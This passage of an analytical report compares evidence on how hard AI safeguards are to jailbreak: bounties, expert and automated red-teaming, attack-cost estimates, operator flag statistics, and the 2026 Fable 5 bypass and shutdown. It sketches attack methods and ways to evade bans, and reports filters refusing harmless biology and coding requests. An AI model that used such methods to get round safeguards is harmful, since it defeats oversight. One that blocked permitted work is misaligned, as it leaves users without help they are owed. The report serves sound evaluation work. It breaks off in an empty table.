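The prototype's testers got feedback on a submission and usually had one chance to improve it. In the public demonstration, people could submit an answer to the automated grader and learn immediately whether it passed. Faster feedback probably helped them by letting them discard bad ideas quickly. But the demonstration also used different questions and a narrower subject, so comparing the two results can't establish how much of the difference came from the grader.

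The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different result if graded again. Most affected participants resubmitted. Anthropic also regraded the work of two participants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, so grading errors probably did not prevent anyone else from winning.

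Real attackers don't have a grader. Anthropic points out that they have to follow a set of instructions to find out whether it is right, which takes much longer than pressing a button. The grader helps a trained chemist less, because a chemist can spot many bad answers by reading them.

Bans would slow real attackers further. Participants in the public demonstration sent almost 900 messages each on average, enough to risk a ban on a live service. Anthropic also left the demonstration's classifiers unchanged so that people could keep attacking the same system.

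The measured hours are therefore probably too low for a member of the public with one account and no grader. They may be about right for a group that can replace its accounts and has an expert to check the answers, if the operator is slow to repair the filter.

### Many testers or one expert

The prototype's 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each, and the 339 participants in the public demonstration averaged about 11. In the later bounties, the person who found the universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier spent 100 hours. If finding it required one person to learn from each failure in turn, a hundred people who each gave up after 26 hours would not have found it, despite spending 2,600 hours in total.

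Adding up hours is reasonable only if each hour has roughly the same chance of success, regardless of who works it and how much they have already learned. All the bounds in hours calculated from the bounties depend on this assumption. The public demonstration is some evidence against it, since all four successes came in the last two days. Attackers may have improved with experience, but the prizes announced on the third day may also have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded people to work harder.

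Attackers' skill varies widely. In Gray Swan's contest, about three quarters of the entrants never succeeded, so many of their hours would have been a poor substitute for a successful entrant's. But a large group tries more kinds of attack than one expert would think of. The best test would probably use a large group for variety and a few experts with enough time to develop the most promising ideas.

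In the bounty for the two-stage cascade, testers sent 569,000 queries, or roughly 5,000 hours of work at the pace of the later campaign, without finding a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic acknowledges that government testers have also found weaknesses in several versions of the classifiers.

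Future bounties could partly address this problem by publishing how long each tester worked and when each success came. Analysts could then estimate the chance that someone who works for 100 hours will succeed, counting those who worked that long and failed. They could also check whether the chance of success per hour rises with experience. If it does, ten people who work for 100 hours each are a harder test of a filter than 100 people who work for ten hours each.

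## Tests by independent evaluators

A bug bounty tests one company's filters under that company's rules. Outside evaluators can attack several companies' systems with the same method, so their results can show how filter strength varies by developer and subject. At the extremes, an expert broke one system in ten minutes, and four systems withstood 1,500 automated attacks.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

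The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) gave these systems little protection.

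An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack on one leading system. Breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks targeted biological misuse and worked about equally well, so the second system took roughly 40 times as long to break.

Differences between companies could account for much of the 40-fold rise, which the UK government presented as a change "between model generations". The Institute did not name the two systems or say that they came from the same company. Davies (2025), the head of the Institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, a tenfold gap.

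Each figure also comes from a single search, and luck affects how quickly a search succeeds. If search times varied like the waiting times between random events, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The kind of attack that succeeds is better evidence of progress than the ratio of search times, because a system that resists published attacks is much safer from people who can only copy them.

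The gap between subjects can be just as large within one model. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Since the model was the same, general capability can't explain the difference, which Davies attributes to the work companies have put into biology in particular. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to defend. The institute also found that, even within one subject, systems answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

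More capable models were not much more resistant to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, so the relationship may differ for questions about weapons.

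The Institute's experts often know more than an outside attacker would. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some layers so they could attack others separately. An equally skilled outsider would need longer to bypass the safeguards than the experts do in tests like these, and the Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

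In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Non-biological requests had taken ten minutes on the earlier model, so the increase suggests that OpenAI had extended its stronger safeguards to cybersecurity. The newspaper did not say how many kinds of request the technique worked for.

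No title among the red team's posts from then until late November 2026 announces a new time. Claude Fable 5 may have ended the Institute's unbroken record, at least for a while, since Anthropic listed the Institute among the testers who had found no universal jailbreak of that model by the time of the company's dispute with the US government. The Institute also depends on companies for early access, and Anthropic has since withheld a model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

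### FAR.AI's assembled attacks

FAR.AI used a program instead of human attackers so it could run the same attacks on every model. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public papers, code and forums, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that one experienced red teamer had built from techniques that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model or subject.

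The test left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, because they cost too much to run at this scale, so it measures resistance only to fixed attacks.

The researchers used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and half were openly malicious. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half moved on to another 24 requests, and those that did so again moved on to the full set. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

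In July 2026, the random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (also called xAI), and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red teamer's combinations included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, for totals of 448 and 249. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The red teamer's combinations worked far more often than the random ones, but both worked best on the same models and domains, so expertise mostly made existing weaknesses easier to exploit.

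The newer Grok 4.5 was not consistently safer than Grok 4.3. The red teamer's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains, and more random combinations worked against it overall.

FAR.AI's automatic judge made the test stricter than the 75% cut-off suggests. On 600 answers graded by humans, it counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. If these error rates were the same for all requests, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of them to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average only 67% and fail the test.

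The judge's misses can't be that evenly spread, since ten combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3. But random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four main models, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this is only weak evidence of good biology safeguards. The judge's misses matter less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because human graders found no successes in 200 randomly chosen attempts on them.

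### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated FAR.AI's best-known prices, $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, by dividing what they had spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They must have spent about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyber requests alone, the average on Grok 4.5 was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI also wrote there that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but this overstates the result, because a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and none worked for biology on Grok 4.5.

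Most attackers need only one universal jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R.

Here c is the price of a query. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A share s of combinations passes and gets a full test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. N is the number of combinations and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try N/W combinations on average to find one that does. R, which corrects for duplication, equals 1 if the working combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike.

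| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | None found (over $14,200) |
| Biological | None found (over $14,200) | None found (over $14,200) | None found (over $14,200) |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | None found (over $14,200) |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | None found (over $14,200) |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | None found (over $14,200) |

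The two methods can give very different prices for the same data. A cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $24 by the simple average and $206 by the other method, possibly because many of the successful combinations were alike. Screening also has a large effect on the price. Without it, an attacker would pay between $719 and $954 in the four domains where Grok 4.5 was jailbroken.

If a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to about 3, the usual 95% upper bound in such cases. The $14,200 has therefore already been divided by about 3. The figure would be $4,700 only if $14,200 were the cost of the failed search.

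The bound is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 7% of attackers would succeed before spending $1,000.

The bound also depends more on how far FAR.AI searched than on how strong a filter is. It is as high for biology on Grok 4.5 as for any domain on Fable 5. It is also the same with or without the screen, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, because screening cuts the queries per combination from 103 to eight when nearly every combination fails. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who skips the screen, the formula gives only about $1,100 for one who uses it. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank first, but $1,100 is only about twice the highest price for Gemini 3.1 Pro and five times the highest for Grok 4.5. The evidence therefore supports the ranking much better than it supports the hundredfold gap in FAR.AI's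 headline.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI based a proposed minimum standard on the same techniques. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably make it give usable help with cyberattacks or with weapons in the other four domains. Timm and colleagues argue that every leading developer could meet it, because competitors already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. Their recommendations include filters on requests and answers, probes, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

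Failing the standard shows that a model is open to fixed attacks built mostly from public parts. Meeting it is less informative, because an attacker who adapts may still succeed. Timm and colleagues make the same point and plan to add adaptive attacks in later versions.

The standard covers only harmful requests, so a developer could meet it by blocking nearly all of chemistry. The paper doesn't discuss this gap. It is a realistic concern, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The standard would be a better test of filter quality if it also limited refusals of harmless requests.

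### Single attempts in Gray Swan's tracker

The December 2026 edition of Gray Swan's tracker covers 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological misuse. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations, and Gray Swan collects attacks through its public contests. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

The tracker reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. In the last two columns of the table, the lower figure applies if repeated attempts never help, and the higher one applies if all ten attempts are independent.

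| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, ten attempts (estimate) | Biological, ten attempts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.4–13% | 2.9–25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.3–21% | 3.3–29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 5.7–44% | 6.2–47% |

The true rates are probably well above the lower ends, given iAfrica's report that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

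All three models were easier to break on biology than on chemistry. FAR.AI found the opposite on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the UK AI Security Institute describes biology as one of the most heavily defended subjects. The tests used different models and different questions, so the biology questions may have been harder to recognise in one test than in another. FAR.AI's judge also missed more successful attacks in biology than in any other domain.

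The gap between models was much wider in the November contest, where entrants did not know which model they were attacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

### Apparent successes, judged again

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an AI model without refusal training to attack Anthropic's models automatically. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. The June version covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1.

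Five AI models from different companies then rated every apparent success again, and Franco counted only those that at least four of them rated harmful. This left 3,217 of 6,840 (47%), so relying on the first judge's ratings alone would have roughly doubled the success rate.

| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
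| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that adapts to the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and adaptive search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst, mainly because persuasion worked much better on it. But Franco attacked it with a newer model, which may have been more persuasive. In the adaptive search on Fable 5.1, the attacker model also did the first round of judging. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because the same model attacked both.

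The ranking also depends partly on how many judges' votes the panel requires to count an answer as harmful. The strictest judge found 20% of the apparent successes harmful, and the most lenient found 66.5%. If one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the highest rate instead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. All the rates could be too low, since the panel never saw harmful answers that the first judge had missed.

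Overall rates hide large differences between subjects. With persuasion and adaptive search combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, while the two Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that chose a model by its overall rate could easily pick the wrong one for its users.

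### Why the tests disagree

| Tester | Attackers | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Experts who adapt, often with inside access | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI | A program that assembles fixed attacks | Number and cost of universal jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan | Attacks that include material from public contests | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
| Franco | An AI model, often adapting to replies | Share of attempts that produce a harmful answer |

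FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, but Franco got hundreds of harmful answers from it. Part of the reason is that FAR.AI does not count a technique that works on only a quarter of the requests in a domain, while Franco counts each harmful answer. FAR.AI's cut-off is useful for judging the risk from a weapon project that needs help at many steps. Franco's rate is more relevant to harms that take only one answer, such as a convincing phishing message.

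Much of the remaining difference between the evaluators' results comes from the type of attack they used. Fixed attacks almost never worked on Opus 4.8 in Franco's study, which agrees with FAR.AI's result. The adaptive attacks that worked in that study are the kind FAR.AI left out. FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is also consistent with the Institute's record of breaking every system, because the Institute's experts change their approach when an attack fails.

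Where the tests cover the same developers, their rankings are more consistent than their scores. OpenAI's models did better than Google's in both FAR.AI's test and Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests, although the models were from different generations. However, Anthropic's results suggest that company rankings may not last. If Fable 5.1 really is easier to persuade than Fable 5, a company's results can worsen with a single update.

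### How much is due to the filters

Most of these tests were attacks on complete services, so a failed attack could be due to a filter, the model's refusal training or both. Timm and colleagues credit the strength of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, but they did not test the layers separately. The Institute could test them separately in its work with OpenAI, but the times it published are for whole systems. Its comparison of subjects within one model rules out general capability as the cause of the gap, but the developer may have strengthened both the filters and the refusal training for biology.

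Franco's data can partly separate the effects of filters and training. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of attempts with persuasion or adaptive search, and Fable 5 in only 56%. A model that refuses usually writes a refusal, so many of the empty responses may have come from filters. Among the attempts that got some text, adaptive search succeeded about equally often on the two models (10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search comes largely from declining to answer. Persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.1%), so Fable 5's training probably helped there.

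These figures don't show what Fable 5 would have done without filters. The blocked requests may have been the ones it was most likely to answer, or ones it would have refused anyway. Franco also says that the study did not model the output filters and monitoring of production services, although some filters may have been active on the service that supplied the models. Cybersecurity requests made up about 9% of the set, so a cyber filter that blocked all of them would account for only about a fifth of Fable 5's empty responses. The rest could have come from filters that reacted to the style of the attacks, or from technical faults.

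The evidence that filters helped is clearest in cybersecurity. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with separate classifiers for dangerous cyber requests. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the combined success rate of persuasion and adaptive search fell by about half across all subjects, but in cybersecurity it fell from 9.24% to 0.28%. Better training could have contributed, but a drop this large in the subject with new filters is hard to explain without them.

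Protection may be weaker in an application that passes blocked requests to another model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests where Fable 5's classifiers trigger. If Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked requests in Franco's study, Fable 5's cybersecurity rate would probably have been much closer to 9%. An attacker whose blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 gets a less capable model, but one that is easier to jailbreak for cyberattacks.

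## Records from live AI services

A company that runs an AI service can see real attempts at misuse, the much larger volume of harmless traffic, and accounts that come back after a block. Outside testers see none of this. But the records are private, so the public mostly learns what the company decides to release.

### What only the operator can see

Bounty testers have permission to attack a system, and almost everything they send is an attack. On a live service, almost all users are honest, and a malicious user can stop for a week and return under another name. Only the operator can check whether a user has a history of blocked requests, whether dozens of new accounts are sending similar messages, and what honest users were working on when the filter blocked them.

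Some misuse can be detected only by looking across many exchanges. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. *AISN #76*, a July 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities this way through almost 29 million exchanges. Each exchange could have looked ordinary on its own. If the accusation is right, a single company was behind all of them, so a count of suspicious exchanges is a poor guide to the number of people responsible.

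Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people using the models through other companies' platforms. It wants the data to detect attacks that spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that its filters blocked by mistake. It deletes nearly all of the data after that. If Anthropic learns of a technique three months after people start using it, it can no longer count most of the people who used it in the first two months.

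How often people try to bypass filters is harder to establish than how often the filters fire. Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that the model's filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions where innocent questions about biology triggered the filters, so the rate of deliberate attempts could be a tiny fraction of it.

### When one flag in six is right

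Because harmful requests are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is only 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' final system would have refused about that share of live Claude traffic. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a filter with this false positive rate that catches 95 of them would also flag about 500 harmless ones, so only about one in six flags would be right.

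In general, if h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

With s at 95% and f at 0.05%, the result depends heavily on h:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
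| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |

The operator doesn't know h and can't work it out from the number of flags alone. If the filter flags 595 exchanges in a million and its false positive rate is 0.05%, about 100 of the million are harmful. If the false positive rate is 0.04%, the same 595 flags imply about 205 harmful exchanges, and if it is 0.055%, about 47. No operator is likely to know its false positive rate that precisely without having people read a sample of what the filter flagged.

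Reviewing 595 flagged exchanges at five minutes each takes about 50 hours. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would need about 620 full-time reviewers to read every flag, so it would probably have another model sort the flags first and send people only the worst. Review can greatly improve accuracy. If reviewers confirm 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones, they uphold about 86 correct flags and 25 wrong ones of the 595, which makes more than three quarters of the upheld flags correct.

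Reviewing flagged exchanges cannot find the five harmful exchanges that the filter missed, because they are among the more than 999,000 that were not flagged. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have only a 5% chance of finding even one, and would have to read about 45% of them to have a 95% chance. Operators therefore search more selectively, for example by checking the history of accounts that have already attracted attention. A careful attacker who never triggers a flag may never appear in the records.

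### Bans and replacement accounts

A false alarm that delays an answer is a nuisance, but a wrongful ban can take away tools someone needs for work. Suppose an honest heavy user sends 1,000 messages a year, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm. A service that banned people at the first flag would ban 39% of such users within a year. Waiting for a third flag would reduce the share to 1.4%, which is still 14,000 wrongful bans per million such users.

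False alarms are concentrated among certain users, which makes a simple count of flags less fair. The first constitutional classifiers blocked more than a quarter of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. A chemist using such a filter could get three flags in an afternoon, while most other users would never get one. The operator needs to know what a person was doing before banning their account for repeated flags.

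Counting flags works better against actual attackers because the filter flags their failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, and the operator bans an account at its third flag. An attacker then has about a 3% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and would need 34 accounts on average to succeed once.

Accounts can be cheap, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum in March 2026 and by June was advertising a hacking tool built on the same techniques. He claimed to have bought an access key for Claude from a reseller for $4. At that price, 34 accounts would cost about $135. One criminal's claim is weak evidence of the usual price, but it suggests that bans work better against people who have no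 such supplier. To stop the others, the operator has to recognise which accounts are linked and close them all at once.

An operator can accept more false alarms when the consequence of a flag is milder. When filters flagged a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passed it to a less capable model. If 100 sessions in a million were harmful, and the filters flagged 5% of all sessions, including every harmful one, only one flagged session in 500 would be harmful. A company could hardly justify banning users on that evidence. Answering them with a less capable model is much easier to defend, although many Fable 5 users still complained.

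### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, which can help with advanced cybersecurity work, to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the service notified the user.

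Anthropic had made these filters stricter than it thought ideal so that it could release the model sooner. In its own tests, which did not include attempts at evasion, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The pre-launch bounty had found no universal jailbreak. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, so Anthropic had reason to expect that someone might find a broad bypass.

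A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 launched. He posted screenshots of what he said were the model's answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of these outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In the company's view, he had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms.

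Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous material. Such a review requires access to everyone's conversations, so outsiders can neither conduct one nor check Anthropic's findings. It also detects only what the reviewers or their software recognise as dangerous. Both the hacker's claim and Anthropic's rebuttal remain unverified.

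### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

In the same week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 and found a simple way to get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which reconstructed the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people on the various sides.

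On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

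The South Korean outlet Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration decided they were enough reason to act. Officials then spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat.

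Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

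### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic replied the same evening that the bypass was narrow. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding would set a standard that, if applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

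Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it because other people can use these models too.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read that report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Moussouris concluded the model had done ordinary defensive work, which it should do. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the order, arguing that models like Fable 5 are good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws. Moussouris knew the subject well and had held government advisory roles, but Anthropic had brought her into the case, and an unnamed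 official dismissed her to Axios as a partisan.

Officials saw it differently. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept those skills from the public. If that was true, a simple bypass within three days of launch was alarming even if the first outputs were harmless. An official might reasonably not want to wait to see what the second group of researchers could produce with it.

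They also objected to how Anthropic had responded. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A senior official complained of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort, according to the privacy association IAPP. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details of the problem. These accounts conflict, and no recording or transcript has settled which is right.

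The most serious allegation, reported by Fox Business, is that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios' sources spoke only of "portions" of those abilities. They also said that the other companies had called officials, which doesn't mean that those companies had found a bypass themselves. Kahn, drawing on Moussouris's review, writes that the technique did not unlock the model's most potent capabilities. The published evidence therefore favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers obtained.

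Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the comparison it published covers only the examples in Amazon's report. If weaker models can match those few results, the results were ordinary, but the same technique might still have worked on harder problems. A better test would apply it to vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was well placed to run such a test, examined the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the original filter deserved that description, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker. But this is Anthropic's account of the researchers' opinion, and a filter that is strong overall can still have one bad gap.

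Concerns unrelated to the filter may also have influenced the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had angered officials by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that would get access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links with China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic and the administration had also fallen out over military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether security concerns or something else had prompted the order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

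According to press accounts of the negotiations, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No company is likely to meet that standard, given how often testers have found new ways around guardrails. Officials had a stronger case for asking how quickly Anthropic would close a known gap, because a company can control that.

### The repair and its side effects

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and notify it of malicious activity. The company also set up a team to watch its channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

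Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. This is a good result for a fix made in under three weeks, but the figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique. The block rate may be quite different if an attacker changes the technique enough.

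The repair may also have changed little for anyone who wanted the kind of help that Amazon's researchers got. Fable 5 now sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If Opus 4.8's own safeguards let the request through, the user gets much the same answer. The new classifier protects the public only to the extent that the technique could have produced help that Opus 4.8 can't give, and Anthropic maintains that nobody had shown this.

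Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure for the increase. Programmers would notice even a small increase. If the false positive rate rose by 0.1 percentage points, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would get one extra false alarm every five days. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already found the first version too restrictive.

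Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for the exact technique in the report, but the extra false alarms support the second. After the model came back, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails", arguing that the flaws stay in the software whether or not a model is allowed to find them. Her argument is strongest for flaws that many tools can find, since attackers have those tools too. If only one model can find a flaw, the filter may delay attackers as well as defenders.

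Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its published rules. It doesn't intend to block the repair of simple or known flaws, and it treats finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available tools can find them too. It still blocks a large fraction of such low-risk requests as part of the safety margin, which means many of Fable 5's false alarms are deliberate.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8 as a fallback. A chart there shows a 100% fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Anyone comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one needs to know how many of the answers came from the model being tested.

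The best published figure on how many of the early blocks were unnecessary comes from biology. After Anthropic rewrote and retrained the biology classifier in August, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model in its own testing. If the mix of questions stayed the same, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on questions that Anthropic later let Fable 5 answer, such as what a blood test result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, so Anthropic says professional biologists can't yet rely on Fable 5 for their research.

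The August figure would be more convincing alongside the rate of missed attacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests, but doesn't say how often. To show that retraining improved the filter, Anthropic would need to publish both error rates from before and after retraining, measured on the same set of requests.

### Bypass claims and who checked them

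During 2026, several people claimed to have broken Claude's safeguards broadly, or came close to doing so. Very few of these claims have been independently checked.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
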